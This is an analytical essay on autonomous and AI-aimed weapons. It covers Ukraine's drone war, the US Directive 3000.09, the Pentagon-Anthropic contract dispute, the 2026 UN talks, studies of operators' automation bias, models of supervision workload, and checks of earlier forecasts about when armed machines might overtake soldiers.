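Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, argued in a 2017 forum post that critics overrate the human judgment that machines would replace. Infantry soldiers often fire at positions rather than individuals, and they memorise rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm for when they may kill. In an artillery attack, an observer asks for fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew shoots, but nobody stops to consider whether the killing is right. When innocent people die, a commander is often blamed for bad procedures, and Bogosian thinks an engineer could likewise be blamed for designing a bad machine.

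He is probably right about the routine, but every person in it can stop the attack. An observer who sees children can cancel the request, and a gunner who recognises the coordinates of the local school can refuse to fire. An army that automated every step would lose those chances. Rules of engagement can also be short because soldiers already know that a boy with a stick isn't a threat. Software will treat him as harmless only if its developers planned for such a case or trained it on enough similar ones.

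Some evidence also suggests that soldiers can be reluctant to kill. Arkin mentions US Army interviews with 400 men in the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have disputed those figures. Human Rights Watch considers such reluctance a safeguard that machines would lack, because it can save people whom the law would allow a soldier to kill. But a soldier's reluctance could also lead to the deaths of comrades who depend on him to shoot.

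Having a person in the chain doesn't guarantee judgement, though. Schwarz and Renic describe a US targeting system in which people approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Bogosian's description fits people working at that speed fairly well.

### A war for survival

Ukraine is short of soldiers, and when jamming stops its drones, its infantry have to face the next assault with less help. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, makes the argument from survival in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". The strike in Zaporizhzhia suggests that Russia is testing such weapons whether or not Ukraine does. If only one side holds back on principle, it puts its own soldiers in more danger.

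The usual reply is that the law of war binds both sides, no matter who started the war or how desperate either side is. If danger to the nation cancelled the rules, they would protect almost nobody, because nearly any government at war can claim that its survival is at stake. The rules already allow for military need, since they require only those precautions that are feasible.

A more practical reply is that Ukraine can get most of what it needs from autonomy without letting a machine choose whom to kill. The ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous just because its software locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. The ban it wants therefore wouldn't cover terminal guidance, the main use of AI against jamming, or guns that shoot down drones. Anyone who defends autonomous weapons as necessary for survival has to justify only those that hunt soldiers by themselves after losing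 contact with their operators.

Ukraine may already have used drones that attack people without a human decision. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in around 2024 with no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said. Operators later sent other drones to check and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media says his statements are the only evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers.

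If no civilians were left in the area, telling fighters from civilians may not have been a serious problem. But a weapon that kills everyone it detects can't spare a man who drops his rifle to surrender. The ICRC thinks using such weapons in large numbers could break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Ukraine has one of the strongest claims to the survival argument, but its defence ministry still requires a person to verify targets, so officially it hasn't fully accepted that argument.

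### A man in a doorway

A man who steps out of a doorway at dusk holding something long and thin might be a fighter raising a rifle, or one about to throw it down. He might also be a farmer with a spade or an old man with a metal cane. Human Rights Watch warns that software could mistake a metal cane for a gun.

A soldier across the street can shout at him, duck behind a wall or take him prisoner. But if the object is a rifle, the soldier may have about a second to live, and shouting gives away the soldier's position. Many soldiers would shoot. The law requires precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, so a soldier who shot him by mistake might not have broken it.

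The pilot of a remotely controlled gun drone can wait before firing, because waiting risks only the aircraft unless friendly soldiers are in the street. He can back away, zoom in and ask a colleague to look at the picture. If the drone has a loudspeaker, he can tell the man to drop what he is holding. If he fires, he can fire once and look again. However, his picture may be worse than the soldier's view, and the link may fail.

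An autonomous gun drone has the same physical options. It could hover until its battery runs low and play a recorded warning. The extra time may not help, because the software may repeat its mistake about the cane for ten more seconds. A warning helps only if the machine can interpret the response, and Human Rights Watch points out that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine. A deaf man may not respond at all. Firing once helps only if the drone can recognise that the man on the ground is no longer a threat.

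There is hardly any time to call off an exploding drone at the end of its dive, because at 100 km/h it covers the last 20 metres in 0.7 seconds. A pilot who still receives the drone's video may be able to steer it away earlier in the dive, and software could in principle do the same. If the pilot handed over to terminal guidance 400 to 500 metres away and then lost the link, the targeted man would have 14 to 18 seconds to put down his rifle and raise his hands, but the pilot could not respond. The explosion could also hit anyone standing behind him in the doorway.

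| What it can do | Soldier | Remotely controlled gun drone | Autonomous gun drone | Exploding drone in its final dive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and look again | Yes, at the risk of his life | Yes, at the risk of the aircraft | Yes, if its developers programmed it to | No |
| Warn the man | Yes, by shouting | Yes, with a loudspeaker | Yes, but the software has to interpret his response | No |
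| Fire once, then reassess | Yes | Yes | Only if it can recognise that he is out of the fight | No |
| Respond to a surrender | Can take him prisoner | Can hold fire until someone arrives | Only if it can recognise the surrender | Can at most swerve away, if there is time |

This comparison is a stronger argument for the gun drone than cost was. The ICRC says the duty to take precautions may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene or give a warning over an autonomous one, if using it is feasible. By the same reasoning, a commander who has both a remotely controlled gun drone and an exploding drone might have to send the gun drone when civilians could be nearby.

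Its advantage is only the chance to use judgement. A pilot whose unit earns points for each verified strike, or who has another target waiting, may fire as quickly as the frightened soldier. An autonomous gun drone with a low confidence threshold could shoot the old man before he was fully out of the doorway, and perfect aim would make it more likely to kill him.

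## What human control amounts to in practice

Most governments say they want people to stay in control of armed machines. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Two months later, Russia told a UN meeting that human control is important for keeping such weapons within the law. Governments disagree about what counts as control. Even where they agree, it is uncertain how many of a machine's mistakes the person in control would catch.

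### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the phrase as ambiguous. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the Pentagon kept the phrase from the previous edition and the phrase has been central to the US position at the UN.

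The Congressional Research Service explains that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. It adds that a commander can exercise human judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without anyone controlling it manually.

The directive therefore doesn't forbid a gun that picks out and shoots people by itself. Nobody has to approve each shot, and an operator doesn't always need to be able to stop the weapon. But three senior officials must approve such a gun before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They must confirm that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. Before the second approval, they also check for realistic tests, trained operators and a completed legal review.

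| Weapon | How the directive classes it | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that times its shots at a person the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised turret that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Autonomous, but only against objects | No |
| Gun drone that picks out soldiers while an operator watches | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Gun drone that picks out soldiers with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

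The last two rows get the same review, although many people would consider an operator with a stop button an important safeguard. The main distinction is whether a person selected the target. An operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. By the same logic, an operator could select five men he has seen in a hedge, but a gun that shoots anyone carrying a rifle would be selecting its own targets.

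An autonomous weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator for further input. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the need is urgent, but the law of war still applies.

The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing targets that no operator had selected if the communications link was lost. The 2023 edition has no such rule. A gun drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would now count as autonomous, so it would need senior review but could still pass.

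The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, so the wording may not last. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reporting, describes a separate revision of US targeting doctrine. People still initiate actions under the current rules, but the revised doctrine reportedly says that AI may come to initiate them under human control, and that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has reasons to make US policy look reckless, but the reported change fits what the Pentagon is doing openly. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later.

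Congress could set firmer limits by law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that is only an early step toward a law.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, over who decides how the military may use them. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose.

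Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement that today's most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He didn't object to such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical for national defence. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged that in court.

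So neither side argued publicly for letting Claude choose whom to kill. But the Pentagon's position was more permissive than Parnell's statement suggests, because "all lawful purposes" would include an autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's review. Anthropic's condition would have ruled out using its models in such a weapon.

The dispute probably matters less for gun drones than for decisions made further from the front. The software that finds a person in a camera image can run on a small onboard computer and doesn't need a large language model. Sputnik relays media reports that US forces planning operations against Iran selected targets with the Maven Smart System, a software platform that used the large language model Claude. In that kind of planning, a person might approve a target suggested by software hours before any weapon is in the air.

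### Russia, China and Ukraine

In September 2026 Russia's delegate said that each state should decide what form human control takes, according to a transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for new bans, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war exists to limit. Russia and the United States would both leave the amount of control to the state that uses the weapon, though the United States has published a review procedure.

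China's delegate said much less at the same session, mainly welcoming the experts' report and asking for a next step that everyone could accept. A Chinese position paper from 2018 described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five traits, the definition covers almost nothing an army would want to buy. It would exclude a gun drone that an operator could recall, even if the drone chose every target by itself.

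Ukraine's defence ministry has a stricter formal policy, which requires a person to verify targets. But Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets, so the policy doesn't seem to cover everything its forces do.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so any government can block them.

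A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the definition a mixed success.

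Sari's main concern is how much the definition covers. An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would probably have left out a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. The new text requires only that the parts operate together. In a network of drones, cameras and guns, a different camera might find each target, so it could be hard to say in advance which machines make up the weapon. Sari also points out that the definition depends on what a system can do. Read literally, it could cover a gun drone with an unused autonomous mode, even if a pilot approved every shot.

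The 2025 draft also stated that a system still counts as autonomous when a human sets the parameters of its targets. Without that clause, an army could program "anyone with a rifle" into a drone and claim that a person had chosen the targets.

The experts disagreed more about the rules than the definition. In August the ICRC (2026) had urged governments to keep the draft's definition and its four paragraphs of prohibitions. Austria's delegate said afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, reports that wording on human control and protection was removed. But the group's chair said the final text still required human judgement and control to ensure that attacks follow the law. Both accounts could be right if the experts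 kept the general requirement but removed some of the detail that would have made it easier to enforce.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as an incomplete record of the group's progress but a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, governments had to decide whether to start those negotiations.

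Governments at the UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

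The conference took no vote on a treaty, because it works by consensus. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, is the nearest thing to a tally. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states backed a resolution on these weapons in December 2024 and three opposed it. The resolution isn't binding, but the vote suggests that willing states could write a treaty outside the conference, as they did for landmines. Russia says moving the discussion would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia or the United States would have little direct effect on the armies closest to fielding these weapons, though it might make the weapons harder to buy and sell.

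### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Many proposals for human control rely on a person to check the machine's choice and reject it if it is wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested how well people do this.

Participants saw a series of eight images, each for less than a second, with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say whether it was enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds. They didn't know that the robot's opinion was random.

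When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in about two-thirds of cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers only about half the time. In the first of two experiments, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second, people trusted a more humanlike robot slightly more, but they deferred to the plainer one as well.

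Participants had to rely on their memory of something they saw for half a second, so those who were unsure had good reason to listen to a second opinion. A drone pilot can often look again. The participants' mistakes also couldn't kill civilians or lead to a court martial. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained pilot would defer, but it shows that people can defer to bad advice even when they believe a life depends on the answer.

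*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examines who defers most to AI. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Sometimes they then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course might make them worse at catching an AI's errors than no course. But most of the participants weren't soldiers, and their mistakes in the survey couldn't hurt anyone.

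To see what this could mean for a gun, take the earlier example of a classifier that is right 95% of the time and flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians in a town. Suppose an operator checks every flag and would judge 70% of them correctly on his own, but defers to the software in two-thirds of the cases where they disagree.

| Who checks the flags | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share of approved targets who are civilians |
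|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| Operator who trusts his own judgement | 13 | 15 | 53% |
| Operator who gives way two-thirds of the time | 17 | 38 | 69% |

The second operator would recognise 34 of the 49 civilians but insist on sparing only 11 of them. Officials could truthfully report that a human approved every shot, even though his approval barely changed who was shot. The figures combine two unrelated situations, so they only illustrate the mechanism. An army could measure the real effect by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many its operators reject.

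An operator who is willing to overrule the software also needs information beyond what it shows him. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew could have refused to fire, but their screen showed a missile, so they fired and killed both airmen. A gun drone's operator can better check the software's judgement if he sees the raw video as well as a box labelled "soldier".

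### How many machines can one person watch?

Ukraine is short of drone pilots as well as infantry, so armies have a strong reason to give each operator more machines. The time left for each decision is then

seconds per decision = seconds between one machine's flags ÷ number of machines

Suppose each gun drone flags a possible target every two minutes on average, and a careful check takes 20 seconds. One operator can then just keep up with six drones, if the flags arrive at perfectly even intervals. In practice they would bunch together, because several drones may see the same group of people at once. Even if the flags arrived independently and at random, a queue would form well before the operator reached his limit. The average wait before he looks at a flag is

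wait = (b × 20 seconds) ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

where b is the share of his time that he spends checking.

| Drones per operator | Seconds available per decision | Share of time spent checking | Average wait before he looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 17% | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 60 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 30 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 24 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 10 | 12 | More than he has | Keeps growing |
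| 20 | 6 | More than he has | Keeps growing |

Going from four drones to five adds half a minute to the average wait, and by then the man in the picture may have gone indoors or put down his rifle. The operator could keep up with ten drones by spending 12 seconds on each flag, but he would have to skip part of the check.

The result depends heavily on how often the drones flag a target. A drone watching an empty field might flag one an hour, and one person could easily supervise dozens of such drones. The same operator would be overwhelmed when an assault began. An army that staffs for an average day would therefore have the least oversight during an assault, when the most people are at risk.

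More operators would solve the problem, but the machines would then save less manpower. Better software could filter out false alarms, but the operator would then see fewer mistakes and might stop expecting them. The US targeting system that Schwarz and Renic described can leave as little as 45 seconds for each decision. An operator might be able to check one clear picture in that time, but could hardly find out who else is in the building.

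In some fights, an operator can't veto a shot in time even if he supervises only one machine. If he needs two seconds to recognise a child looking round a corner and a self-aiming gun needs half a second to fire, his veto comes too late. Adding a two-second delay would make the veto useful, but it would remove much of the gun's advantage over a soldier.

Jamming also puts pressure on human control, because a gun that must wait for approval can't fire once an enemy cuts the link. Terminal guidance solves this for an exploding drone because the pilot has already picked the target. A gun drone that loses its link before anyone has picked a target can either return without firing or select a target on its own. Commanders who have watched jammed drones return unused while their infantry came under attack will be tempted to let the drones select targets.

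### Approving a shot, an area or only a veto

Armies can divide the work between people and machines in several ways. An operator might approve every shot, a commander might approve an area and a period in which the machine may fire by itself, or an operator might watch and stop shots he thinks are wrong. People catch different mistakes under each arrangement.

| What goes wrong | Approval of each shot | Approval of an area and time | Veto only |
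|---|---|---|---|
| The army sends the weapon to a place full of civilians | The operator may notice, but has to reject them one by one | The commander can prevent it, if he knows who is there | The operator may notice after the first shots |
| The software mistakes a spade for a rifle | Caught if the picture is clear and the operator trusts his own eyes | Not caught | Caught if the operator reacts in time |
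| A civilian walks in later | Caught if the operator recognises him as a civilian | Only a short time limit helps | Caught if the operator is looking |
| A soldier surrenders | The operator can refuse the next shot | Not caught | Caught if the operator is looking |
| Too many flags arrive at once | Unchecked targets survive | Makes no difference | The machine fires at unchecked targets |
| The link fails | The gun stops | The gun continues within its limits | Nobody can stop the gun, unless it is built to hold fire |

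Requiring an operator to approve each shot works much like letting him veto it when he has plenty of time, but not when he is overloaded. Ten drones that each flag a target every two minutes produce 300 flags an hour, and an operator who takes 20 seconds over each can check 180. If every shot needs his approval, the drones don't fire at the other 120 targets, and a fighter may escape. If he has only a veto, they fire at all 120 and may kill a civilian he never checked. The choice between approval and veto therefore matters more than whether a human is involved.

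In some places, approving an area may protect civilians better than checking each shot, even though it sounds like the weakest form of control. In the earlier example, in a stretch of trenches, the same software flagged 86 fighters and, on average, half a civilian. A commander who allowed the gun to operate only there would avoid nearly all the mistakes it would make in town. In the town, the operator who deferred to the software approved 38 civilians as targets, even though he looked at every one.

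A commander can have real control over a weapon without approving every shot, by limiting where it operates, for how long and against what. This control can be real because the commander makes these decisions calmly and can check them with intelligence and legal advice. Navies have long relied on it for guns such as the Phalanx. The US directive also sets limits on time and area, and the ICRC wants such limits on any autonomous weapons that remain legal.

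The limits have to be tight to be worth much. Suppose a civilian wanders into an evacuated sector once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives while the gun is active is

chance = 1 − e^(−hours active ÷ 10)

which gives 5% for half an hour, 18% for two hours and 91% for a full day. A commander who switches the gun on for half an hour during an assault is taking a much smaller risk than one who leaves it on overnight, even though both can say that they set a time limit. He could also cap the ammunition. A gun loaded with ten rounds can't kill fifty people, whatever goes wrong with its software.

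Limiting the type of target works well for objects such as jet-powered drones, but a limit such as "armed men" is much weaker because it depends on the same software that might mistake a spade for a rifle.

Limiting an attack to a set area would not protect a soldier who surrenders inside it. The ten quadcopters that reportedly flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut could have stayed within every limit on place and time and still killed a soldier with his hands up.

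## When armed machines might overtake soldiers

Machines already beat soldiers at some kinds of shooting and may never beat them at others, so a single date for "overtaking" would mean little. Six milestones are easier to check, and armies could reach them decades apart.

| Milestone | Reached by December 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A machine matches a trained shooter on a range | Yes, on still targets | Chinese developers' tests, including the rifle drone's in December 2025 |
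| Automatic guns shoot down drones in service | Yes, by October 2026 | The Ukrainian air force's announcement |
| An army regularly uses remotely controlled guns on ground robots | Only in some units | The Droid in 2025 and NC13 in 2026 |
| Guns choose and shoot people by themselves | No confirmed case | Reports of such attacks concern exploding drones |
| Gun drones cost less per hit than exploding drones | No sign of it | Nobody has published their hits per flight or their losses |
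| Machines replace most riflemen | No | Infantry still clear buildings and hold ground |

The range result is less impressive than it sounds, since the rifle drone only matched an ordinary trained soldier.

Gun robots are also rarer than the videos make them seem. Ukraine's ground robots completed 111,377 missions between January and August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, but soldiers have used them in only "dozens" of assaults. Even a hundred assaults would be less than 0.1% of that total. Counting robots that guard positions with guns would raise the number of armed missions, but probably not enough to make them common.

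Some armed robots don't carry rifles or machine guns. Of the 28 that reportedly attacked near Lyman, two had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had anti-tank launchers and eight were built to explode, according to Russian claims relayed by Defense Express. Russian sources say their side repelled the attack, and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won.

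Machines have moved many riflemen away from the front without making soldiers safe. In *The future of war is the future of society*, Smith quotes Michael Kofman, an analyst of the war, who wrote in 2025 that Ukraine kept very little infantry forward. In many brigades, the infantry's share of casualties had fallen, while drone operators and supply troops suffered more. An army can do without most of its riflemen and still need nearly as many people.

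### Smith's essay and its date

Smith dates his Quartz essay to 2013, but early 2014 is more likely. The essay mentions Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist whose letter defending the rich caused an uproar in January 2014. Smith's blog post on the same theme, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), came out on 11 March, and the American religious magazine First Things published *The New Gunpowder* (2014), a response to his argument, six days later.

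Smith expected drones to get the tools to fight people "all by themselves" within "the next couple of decades", which means by about 2034.

In 2025 he declared the prediction "utterly vindicated", though later in the same article he acknowledged that humans still piloted the drones. *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* had described the drones of the time as "just remote-control weapons" and predicted autonomous ones. He was early in correctly predicting that cheap drones would drive infantry off open ground. His forecast about autonomy has eight years left, and the strike in Zaporizhzhia suggests it may well come true.

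He also predicted that a rich few with robot armies would no longer need to fear everyone else. So far, cheap drones have mostly helped Ukraine resist a larger country, but this is weak evidence against his prediction because Ukraine's drones still need thousands of willing pilots.

### Kokotajlo and Thor

Kokotajlo's list was for 2040, so most of it can't be proved wrong yet. Thor gave no dates, but proposed a force based on "current or near term tech", so it is fair to make a first check after two years.

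| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2020: self-aiming guns will help a lot against drones | Right |
| Kokotajlo, 2020: an explosive drone with a grenade-sized charge might cost $10,000 | Much too high, as he suspected. FPV drones cost about $500 |
| Kokotajlo, 2020: an enemy might hang nets everywhere to stop drones | Right, though he offered it only as an example |
| Kokotajlo, 2020: infantry with self-aiming rifles will pin down infantry without them | No public example, with 14 years left |
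| Thor, 2024: sniper drones may make exploding drones unnecessary | Wrong so far |
| Thor, 2024: drones carrying anti-tank missiles will destroy armour | Mostly wrong, because FPV drones do it more cheaply |
| Thor, 2024: jamming will do little against autonomous drones | Too early. Armies turned to fibre-optic cable first |
| Thor, 2024: drones will favour defence when the sides are fairly even | Broadly right in Ukraine |
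| Smith, 2025: very fast guns will be the first defence against swarms | Promising, but turrets have only begun to shoot down single drones |

Thor acknowledged several of these errors in the December 2025 update to *Drone Wars Endgame*. Besides conceding the point about sniper drones, he called missile-carrying drones less favoured or obsolete, and was surprised that so many drones still used cables and that nets still worked.

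Kokotajlo did better partly because he committed to less. For example, he didn't choose between gun drones and exploding drones. He was bolder about command and control (how well an army gathers information and acts on it), which he expected to matter more than everything else on the list combined. The evidence that coordination explains much of Ukraine's recovery fits that view. One reader's 2020 prediction to him that the next two decades would change war even less than the previous two already looks wrong.

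All three men foresaw that small flying machines would become important, but Smith and Thor paid too little attention to the crudest version, a cheap drone with an explosive charge and a human pilot. Their oversight is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that a more elegant machine, such as an AI-aimed gun drone, will win.

### What officials expect

In September 2025, President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that war was heading towards drones that fight with "no human involved, except the few who control AI systems", as Michigan Public's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race* (2025) reports. He described current drones as simple, mass-produced and "without AI yet", according to Washington Examiner's *World is ‘living through the most destructive arms race’: Zelensky*. Some drones already used AI when he spoke. Within about a year, AI-guided drones were hitting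 Russian convoys in large numbers, so war was moving in the direction he had predicted.

At the UN in September 2026, he warned of a real possibility that AI, as well as people, would begin making battlefield decisions in 2027, RBC-Ukraine reports. This is too vague to score, because it had already happened in July if a drone choosing a propane tank counts as a decision, while 2027 seems very early if he meant AI deciding which village to attack. He also had a reason to name an early date, since he was arguing that the war must end before armies reach that point.

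The trade council of Ukrainian arms makers told RBC-Ukraine that the trend was real, but that in most combat systems the software detects and calculates while a commander or operator decides whether to fire. Serhii Honcharov, who heads an association of defence companies, told the outlet that the battlefield could change greatly in three months, let alone a year.

Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues, which points to 2029 to 2031 (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). He means that each side would link its weapons and data in one network that recommends decisions at every level. This would not require guns that choose their own targets. In Tsvok's forecast, human commanders still receive the recommendations, although he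 thought AI might eventually outpace them.

Fedorov's plan to mount an assault without infantry within a year is easier to check. The attack near Lyman may have been a failed attempt at such an assault.

None of these officials gave a probability. Public forecasting platforms, where people assign probabilities to precisely worded questions, don't seem to have a question about guns that select human targets. A question they could score would be "Before 2031, will a UN body or two major news organisations conclude that a gun selected and shot a person without human approval?"

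### What could speed things up

War speeds up the adoption of these machines more than anything else. Ukraine's monthly ground-robot missions more than tripled between January and August 2026, doubling about every four months. That rate can't continue for long, since two more years of it would mean 1.6 million missions a month. But it shows how quickly an army short of soldiers can adopt a machine it finds useful.

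Peace can have the opposite effect. An article on the website of CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, noted that the Pentagon's 2014 budget request for unmanned systems was a third lower than the year before, partly because fewer American soldiers were in combat. According to the article, many soldiers were also happy to have robots that defuse bombs but troubled by robots that might replace their comrades.

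Software has recently started to replace some of the people who drive ground robots. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. The crew had mapped the route beforehand, so a shell crater made since then might still cause trouble.

In December, the manufacturer Tencore and Ukraine's Achilles brigade announced that AI had driven robots on a combat mission, which Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) calls the world's first. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) points out that Tencore, in an interview published three weeks earlier, had called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first. The software steers the robot but doesn't aim a gun. It still matters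 for armed robots, because an operator who doesn't have to drive can watch for targets or look after a second robot.

Cheaper onboard computers will help too, but they may help exploding drones more than gun drones. An exploding drone destroys its computer in every attack, while a reusable machine can spread the cost over many flights. In the earlier example, a $10,000 gun drone had to average 16 flights to match a $500 exploding drone on cost. If both now need a $300 computer and their hit rates stay the same, the gun drone needs only about 10 flights. If the price of the computer falls to $50, it needs about 15. Cheaper computers may therefore make gun drones less competitive, unless they also enable gun drones to hit many more people per flight.

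General progress in AI could matter most. Kokotajlo made the list because he thought advanced AI might quickly deliver technologies that would take human engineers 20 years. If he is right, his date of 2040 is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. AI systems could write the fire-control software, run millions of simulated firefights and look for design faults before anyone builds a prototype.

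### What could slow things down

Proper testing is slow. Suppose a commander wants to be 95% confident that a gun wrongly fires in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with people it should spare. The gun has to get through about 3,000 such encounters without a mistake. At 50 staged encounters a day, that takes two months. If Honcharov is right that the battlefield can change in three months, the software will need an update and another trial soon after it passes the first. An army in danger of losing will be tempted to skip the second trial.

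Peacetime armies also buy weapons slowly. The Pentagon's two senior reviews of guns that choose human targets may prevent serious mistakes, but they also give an army at war a head start.

International law is unlikely to stop armed machines soon. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told world leaders, "Killer robots must have no place in our future" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Less than an hour later, President Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI. The UN talks are very unlikely to produce a binding treaty before 2029. National rules could restrict these weapons sooner, and so could public anger after a massacre.

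Countermeasures can delay a weapon without defeating it. Armies still hang nets over roads, for example, even though Thor thought two drones could get through where one couldn't. Automatic gun turrets also keep improving, and as they get better at shooting down exploding drones, they get better at shooting down gun drones that hover to aim.

The success of exploding drones may be the biggest obstacle to gun drones. Ukraine already has factories, pilots, spare parts and a points system for exploding drones. An engineer who makes FPV drones hit 10% more often improves millions of them, while one who improves a gun drone helps a handful of crews. Gun drones might be better in principle but never get enough money or testing for anyone to show it. Ground robots face less of this competition because exploding drones can't provide sustained fire.

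### Why bodies and batteries improve more slowly

Once software works on one drone, an army can copy it to thousands overnight. This is why terminal guidance spread through much of Ukraine's drone force in about a year. But someone has to build each motor, gun mount and battery, carry it to the front, and replace it after an FPV drone hits it.

Physics also limits what better software can do for an aircraft. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover rises roughly as

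power ∝ weight^1.5

If a gun and its ammunition make a drone 25% heavier, the drone needs about 40% more power (1.25^1.5 ≈ 1.4), and the same battery lasts 28% less time. Batteries store perhaps 5% more energy per kilogram each year, and at that rate it takes 14 years to double. A ground robot doesn't spend energy staying in the air, which is another reason to expect guns to work well on ground robots before they do on drones.

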